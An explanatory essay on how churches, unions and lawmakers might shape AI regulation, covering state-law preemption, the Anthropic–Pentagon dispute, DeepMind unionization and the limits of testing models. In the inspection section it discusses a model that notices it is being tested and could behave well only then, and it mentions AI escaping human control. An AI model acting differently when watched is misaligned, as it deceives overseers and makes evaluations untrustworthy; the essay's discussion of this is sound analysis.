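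In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. In January 2026 a coalition of organizations asked Congress for a temporary override so that companies would face "a single, predictable standard" while lawmakers worked on a national one (R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026)). In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

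State lawmakers also organized against that draft, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. Some individual congregations opposed it too. All Saints Episcopal Church in Pasadena, California, wrote a letter for members to send to their representative and senators (*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). American churchgoers had written similar letters on debt relief, but a handful of Republican votes decided that issue, and several of those Republicans were open to scriptural arguments. In late November, the secular privacy group EPIC was still fighting federal attempts to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

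### The theologians' brief for Anthropic

In March 2026 a group of Catholic scholars filed an amicus brief defending the AI company Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon over the company's rules. The Pentagon had ended Anthropic's contract because the company refused to allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It had also labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a first for an American company according to Catholic World Report's *Catholic ethicists file amicus brief backing Anthropic in Pentagon dispute*. Trump told all government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in Washington, arguing that the government was punishing it for what it had said and had denied it due process, according to Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026).

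On 13 March fourteen Catholic theologians, philosophers and ethicists filed a friend-of-the-court brief in the San Francisco case. Such a brief lets outsiders give a judge information or arguments, which the judge may ignore. The fourteen wrote that Anthropic had acted as "a responsible and moral corporate citizen" and was no threat to the supply chain (OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown*). According to Zeale's *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists support AI company's suit against government*, they also said that they did not necessarily support Anthropic or the goals of AI development.

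Many others filed briefs on the same side. Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Former Judges Side With Anthropic and Raise Concerns About Pentagon's use of* mentions nearly 150 retired federal and state judges. Retired judges are better placed than theologians to tell a court when officials have exceeded their powers. In the Washington case, a taxpayers' group argued that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and threatened the free market, according to BCLP, the law firm that wrote its brief.

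The first rulings were split. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that Anthropic would likely show they were illegal retaliation for its public criticism. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. Lin's reasoning followed Anthropic's First Amendment claim, which did not require her to decide whether the company was morally right about weapons, so she would very probably have ruled the same way without the theologians' involvement.

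Their brief may have mattered more to Catholics who followed the case, since it connected the church's position on autonomous weapons to a company's costly decision. But even a final victory for Anthropic would protect only a company's freedom to refuse the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon could still buy models from a competitor that accepted them.

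## How regulating frontier AI differs from regulating factories

Factory workers could stop production, and in several countries parties and unions turned workers' demands into bills. Reformers had decades to work out the details, and inspectors could check whether employers obeyed. Few of these conditions hold for frontier AI. Regulators would have fewer companies to oversee, however, because only a handful build the leading models, while labor law had to reach thousands of workshops. AI's effects on jobs are the most similar to the problems that labor law dealt with. The least similar are catastrophic risks, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping someone start a pandemic.

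### What unions have won on AI

When miners went on strike, they cost the mine's owner money from the first day. Most people harmed by AI can't put that kind of pressure on the companies that make it, because they don't work there. A job applicant rejected by an AI program, for example, can't halt production at OpenAI. If she already has a job and a union, though, she may have some say over how her employer uses AI.

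American unions have used this leverage with some success. The president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, says in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) that 85 to 90 of its contracts have explicit AI provisions. After Politico introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without the union's permission, its reporters forced management into arbitration, and management dismantled the tools. The Culinary Workers Union won a rule requiring casinos to warn workers before introducing new technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*.

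Film and television actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won a ban on using their digital replicas without their consent. In June 2026 they ratified a new contract that their leaders say protects them against synthetic performers. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reports that more than 90% of those voting approved it, though only about 19% of members voted.

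Workers at ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, won a contract that requires management to notify the union and negotiate before introducing new AI tools. The contract also requires AI to support workers and not replace them. Microsoft had endorsed much the same principle when it signed the Rome Call in 2020, but the Call gave workers no way to enforce it, whereas the union can enforce the contract.

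Union contract rules on workplace software cover few American workers. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports that about 38% of surveyed union members said their contract had at least one provision on software that manages or monitors workers. Unions represent only 11.2% of American workers, according to Axios, so perhaps 4% of the workforce has such protection. The contracts also govern how employers use AI, and none of those described here limits what a developer may build.

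Catholic workers' associations gave Leo XIII's teaching some force because their members could strike. People who merely use AI or lose work to it have no equivalent leverage. This makes it harder for a church to act on their behalf, but also gives it a reason to, because people without leverage most need someone to speak for them. Jubilee 2000 spoke for the citizens of indebted countries, who had no votes in Congress. However, debt relief cost rich countries little, while protecting jobs from AI could cost employers a great deal.

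### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The people who build frontier models have a lot of leverage for such a small group. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board restored Sam Altman as chief executive, and within days the board agreed. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons.

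Google's parent company dropped that pledge in February 2025. Staff at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, then began to organize, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes WIRED's reporting. In May 2026, UK staff sought to form what would be the first union at a frontier AI lab, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). The company declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

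On 12 November two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. WIRED puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, while *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts it at 1,200. A recent law has made recruiting easier by giving unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google is letting another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

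The organizers want Google to leave its agreements with the American and Israeli militaries, and want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. DeepMind's lawyers argue that a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. They have a strong case, because under British law the recognition that the committee can order covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. The staff could therefore win the ballot and still have no right to negotiate over a weapons contract, so they would have to rely on the company's fear of losing them. Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the drive, reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years because its researchers are so hard to replace.

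One resignation may have changed more so far than the union has. In October, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had left over the company's military contracts. She also published her employment agreement, which barred her from criticizing DeepMind for life. According to Steinhorn, the company is now looking to amend those clauses for existing staff.

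In public, the DeepMind organizers appeal to Google's former principles and to the war in Gaza, and religious teaching plays no visible part in their campaign. But churches have relevant experience. Since 1973, American law has protected many doctors and nurses who refuse on religious or moral grounds to take part in abortions, and Catholic bishops have long defended such protections. Bishops could ask legislatures to extend the same right to engineers who refuse to work on weapons. The request would be simple to state, and courts could enforce the right.

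### Churchgoers and union members then and now

Catholic organizations that once carried papal teaching to workers have lost much of their base. The figures below come from surveys, church counts and union records, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Country | Weekly church attendance | Share of workers in unions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 75% of Catholics in 1955, 39% in 2014–17 | About 11% in 1933, a third in the mid-1950s, 10% now |
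| Germany | About 50% of Catholics in 1950 (West Germany), under 7% in 2024 | About 35% in 1960 (West Germany), 16% in 2019 |
| Belgium | About 43% of the whole population in 1967, 11% in 1998 | About 40% in 1960, 49% in 2019 |

Sermons now reach a small minority of German Catholics, and the parties and workers' associations that might have repeated a pope's message have shrunk or become secular. Technology workers are even harder to reach through unions, which represent 4.4% of Americans in computer occupations, according to Axios.

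Unions could still revive despite their decline. The share of American workers in unions was about as low in 1933 as it is today, but it had more than doubled by 1939, after mass strikes and a law that protected organizing. In July 2026, union leaders gave Google's executives a petition from 4,500 workers asking for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Belgium's Christian unions kept their members as church attendance fell, but many of those members may never read a papal encyclical.

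The Catholic Church has grown in places where few frontier models are built. In 1910 about two-thirds of the world's Catholics lived in Europe and only about 1% in sub-Saharan Africa. By 2023 Africa had some 281 million Catholics, a fifth of the world total, and Asia had about a ninth. China, the main Asian country that builds leading models, has few Catholics and supervises them closely. A bishop in Kinshasa or Manila may be able to influence a president, but that president cannot dictate how a Californian company trains its models.

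African and Asian governments can regulate the work that AI companies send to their countries. People in Kenya and the Philippines label data and screen disturbing material for these companies, usually through contractors. In May 2023, more than 150 such workers in Nairobi voted to form a union. Their situation resembles the one Leo XIII described, in which poor workers had a distant employer and little bargaining power. Many of them live near a parish. The companies could respond to regulation by moving the work to another country, which is easier than moving a steel mill.

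### How much time there is

Forty-seven years passed between *Rerum Novarum* and the Fair Labor Standards Act. An equal delay after Leo XIV's encyclical would last until 2073. The American delay was unusually long because the Supreme Court blocked wage laws for part of that time. Massachusetts passed the first state minimum wage after 21 years, and the Netherlands adopted the eight-hour day after 28. John A. Ryan published *A Living Wage* sooner, only fifteen years after *Rerum Novarum*.

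AI developers replace their models within months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. A study of one model's behavior may be out of date before a legislator reads it.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence came from METR, which measures what AI can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speedup.

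The forecasters, who belong to the AI Futures Project, have overestimated the pace of progress at some times and underestimated it at others. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of them, found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But in August 2026 even their fastest model gave less than a 4% chance of the speedup that they inferred from METR's report three months later. The exact year matters less here than the rough timescale. If their forecast is ten years too early, such a system will arrive in 2037, eleven years after Leo XIV's letter, which is less time than Ryan's book took to appear.

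Some of the law is also slower than the forecast. The EU's postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI start only in December 2027. Delay could deprive AI researchers of their leverage, because a company that prefers AI to its researchers has little reason to fear a strike. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want to unionize before companies can call them replaceable.

Priests, scholars and unions may therefore not have time to repeat the slow work that Pius XI described. But some labor laws passed quickly once politics had shifted. Belgium passed its child labor law less than four years after the riots of 1886, and the Netherlands adopted the eight-hour day within a year of the revolutionary scare of November 1918. Legislators in a hurry use what is available, and Ryan had model bills ready when Minnesota and Wisconsin took up the minimum wage. A religious body with a finished draft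 on AI could benefit in the same way after an accident or a wave of layoffs, though the American bishops' task force has not published one.

Some religious channels have an advantage over others because they work faster. A pope can issue a letter without winning an election, and a company can add a sentence suggested by a reviewer to its model constitution at the next revision.

### What an inspector can check

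A factory inspector could time a shift, count the children at the machines and read the payroll. Employers still cheated, but when the Brooklyn laundry manager made the women who worked for him hand back their raises, they knew it and could tell someone.

A labor inspector can check wages in a factory's payroll, but no comparable record shows a model's values. A large model consists of billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training, and researchers understand only part of what they do. Testers therefore mostly observe how the model acts in various situations. If they run 10,000 independent conversations and see no misconduct, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that holds 100 million conversations a day could misbehave in 30,000 of them.

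Even that calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the output of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model during tests sometimes included remarks that it was probably being tested. A model that can detect tests might behave well only when it detects one, much as a foreman might send the children home on the day of an inspection. A factory inspector could respond by returning unannounced, but an AI tester has to work out what revealed the test.

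The results of tests for dangerous abilities depend on the testers' skill and tools far more than the measured length of a factory shift does. If a model fails to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, the testers have learned only that it failed with their questions and tools. Someone with better questions or specialized software may later get the model to explain it.

Regulators do have some advantages with AI. They can run the same test on a model thousands of times, which they can't do with a factory foreman. They can also check whether a company tested its model, published the results, or kept a human reviewer for decisions about benefits or loans. Rules requiring these steps are close to ordinary factory law, but they measure a company's precautions rather than the safety of its model, so a company could follow them all and still release an unsafe one.

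Weak inspection makes it harder for religious teaching to become law. A wage board could turn Leo XIII's standard into a specific wage, but a demand that models have good values leaves each company to judge its own compliance. When outsiders cannot check a product, however, they depend more on the honesty of the people who made it, and churches can defend those who speak out. The Protestant investigators of 1920 learned about the twelve-hour day partly from steelworkers. A similar inquiry into AI would run into confidentiality and nondisparagement clauses. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that such clauses frustrate employees at DeepMind's London office. Churches could ask legislators to void these clauses when an employee reports a danger, and a judge could apply that rule without understanding how a model works.

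Religious institutions could also investigate data work themselves. Hiruy Gebreegziabher, who studies exploitation by the technology industry, says in the National Catholic Register article *What Does ChatGPT Have to Do With Slavery?* that abuses in mines and factories are easier to document because the work and the goods are physical. Data work is remote and scattered, which makes it hard to trace who does what and where. Parishes could ask local data workers about their pay and hours, even though a diocese cannot test a frontier model.

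### A few companies and rival governments

So few companies lead AI development that a pope could meet all their heads at once, and some of these companies already send people to the Vatican. Labor reformers could not rely on persuading mill owners one at a time, because competitors could undercut any owner who agreed. Regulators would benefit too, because they could cover most frontier development by monitoring a few firms.

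The same firms can afford to resist regulation. Lauren McFerran, head of the technology institute at the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, blames large lobbying budgets for how little Congress has done about AI at work, according to Axios. The few executives who run these firms are easy to meet but may be hard to persuade, and one company that refuses can undo the others' restraint.

Kaiser Wilhelm II and Leo XIII also worried about competition between countries. But a country that shortened working hours too early could lose some cloth orders and then change its law. If AI begins to improve AI, a lead of a few months might grow until rivals could never catch up. A government that believes this will give up a great deal to move quickly, and American officials already cite China when they reject regulation. The Holy See has little influence in Beijing and lacks full diplomatic relations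 with it.

Rivalry can also be a reason for restraint. Lifland and colleagues warn that if companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself, so hurrying would not secure the lead meant to justify it. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which somebody would have to broker. The Holy See has diplomats in most countries and no AI company to protect, and Pope Francis helped the United States and Cuba restore relations in 2014. But both governments wanted that deal, and neither Washington nor Beijing has asked the Vatican to mediate on AI.

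### Jobs and catastrophic risk

People who lose work to AI know they have lost it, can describe the harm and can organize with others in the same position. Legislators also have laws to build on. The American WARN Act of 1988 requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Axios points out that Congress wrote it for factory closures, which leaves gaps for remote staff, contractors and gradual cuts. A bishop who wanted to close those gaps could specify the notice period and the workers covered, and an inspector could check compliance from company records.

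The resemblance to the 1890s would weaken if AI could do nearly all white-collar work. Leo XIII, Pius XI and Ryan all assumed that employers needed workers, so a family could live on a wage if the law made it high enough. A minimum wage would not help people whom no employer needed, and their families would have to live on public payments or income from property. The wider ownership that Leo and Ryan wanted may suit such an economy better than the living wage.

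People trying to prevent an AI catastrophe have almost none of the advantages that labor reformers had. Belgian reformers could point to children working in mines and factories. An AI catastrophe has no victims yet who could strike, testify or vote, and a country might not get the chance to legislate after one. Deciding which models are too dangerous also takes technical knowledge that churches lack. Their best argument for being heard is that they speak for people whom no union or industry represents, including those not yet born.

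Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent for frontier AI than factories are. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops called for a verifiable halt to the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons. Four years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, mainly because Soviet policy had changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. Each side could check the other's compliance by sending inspectors to its bases to count the missiles. Governments would have no equally simple way to confirm that a rival had stopped training a forbidden AI model, though large data centers are hard to hide.
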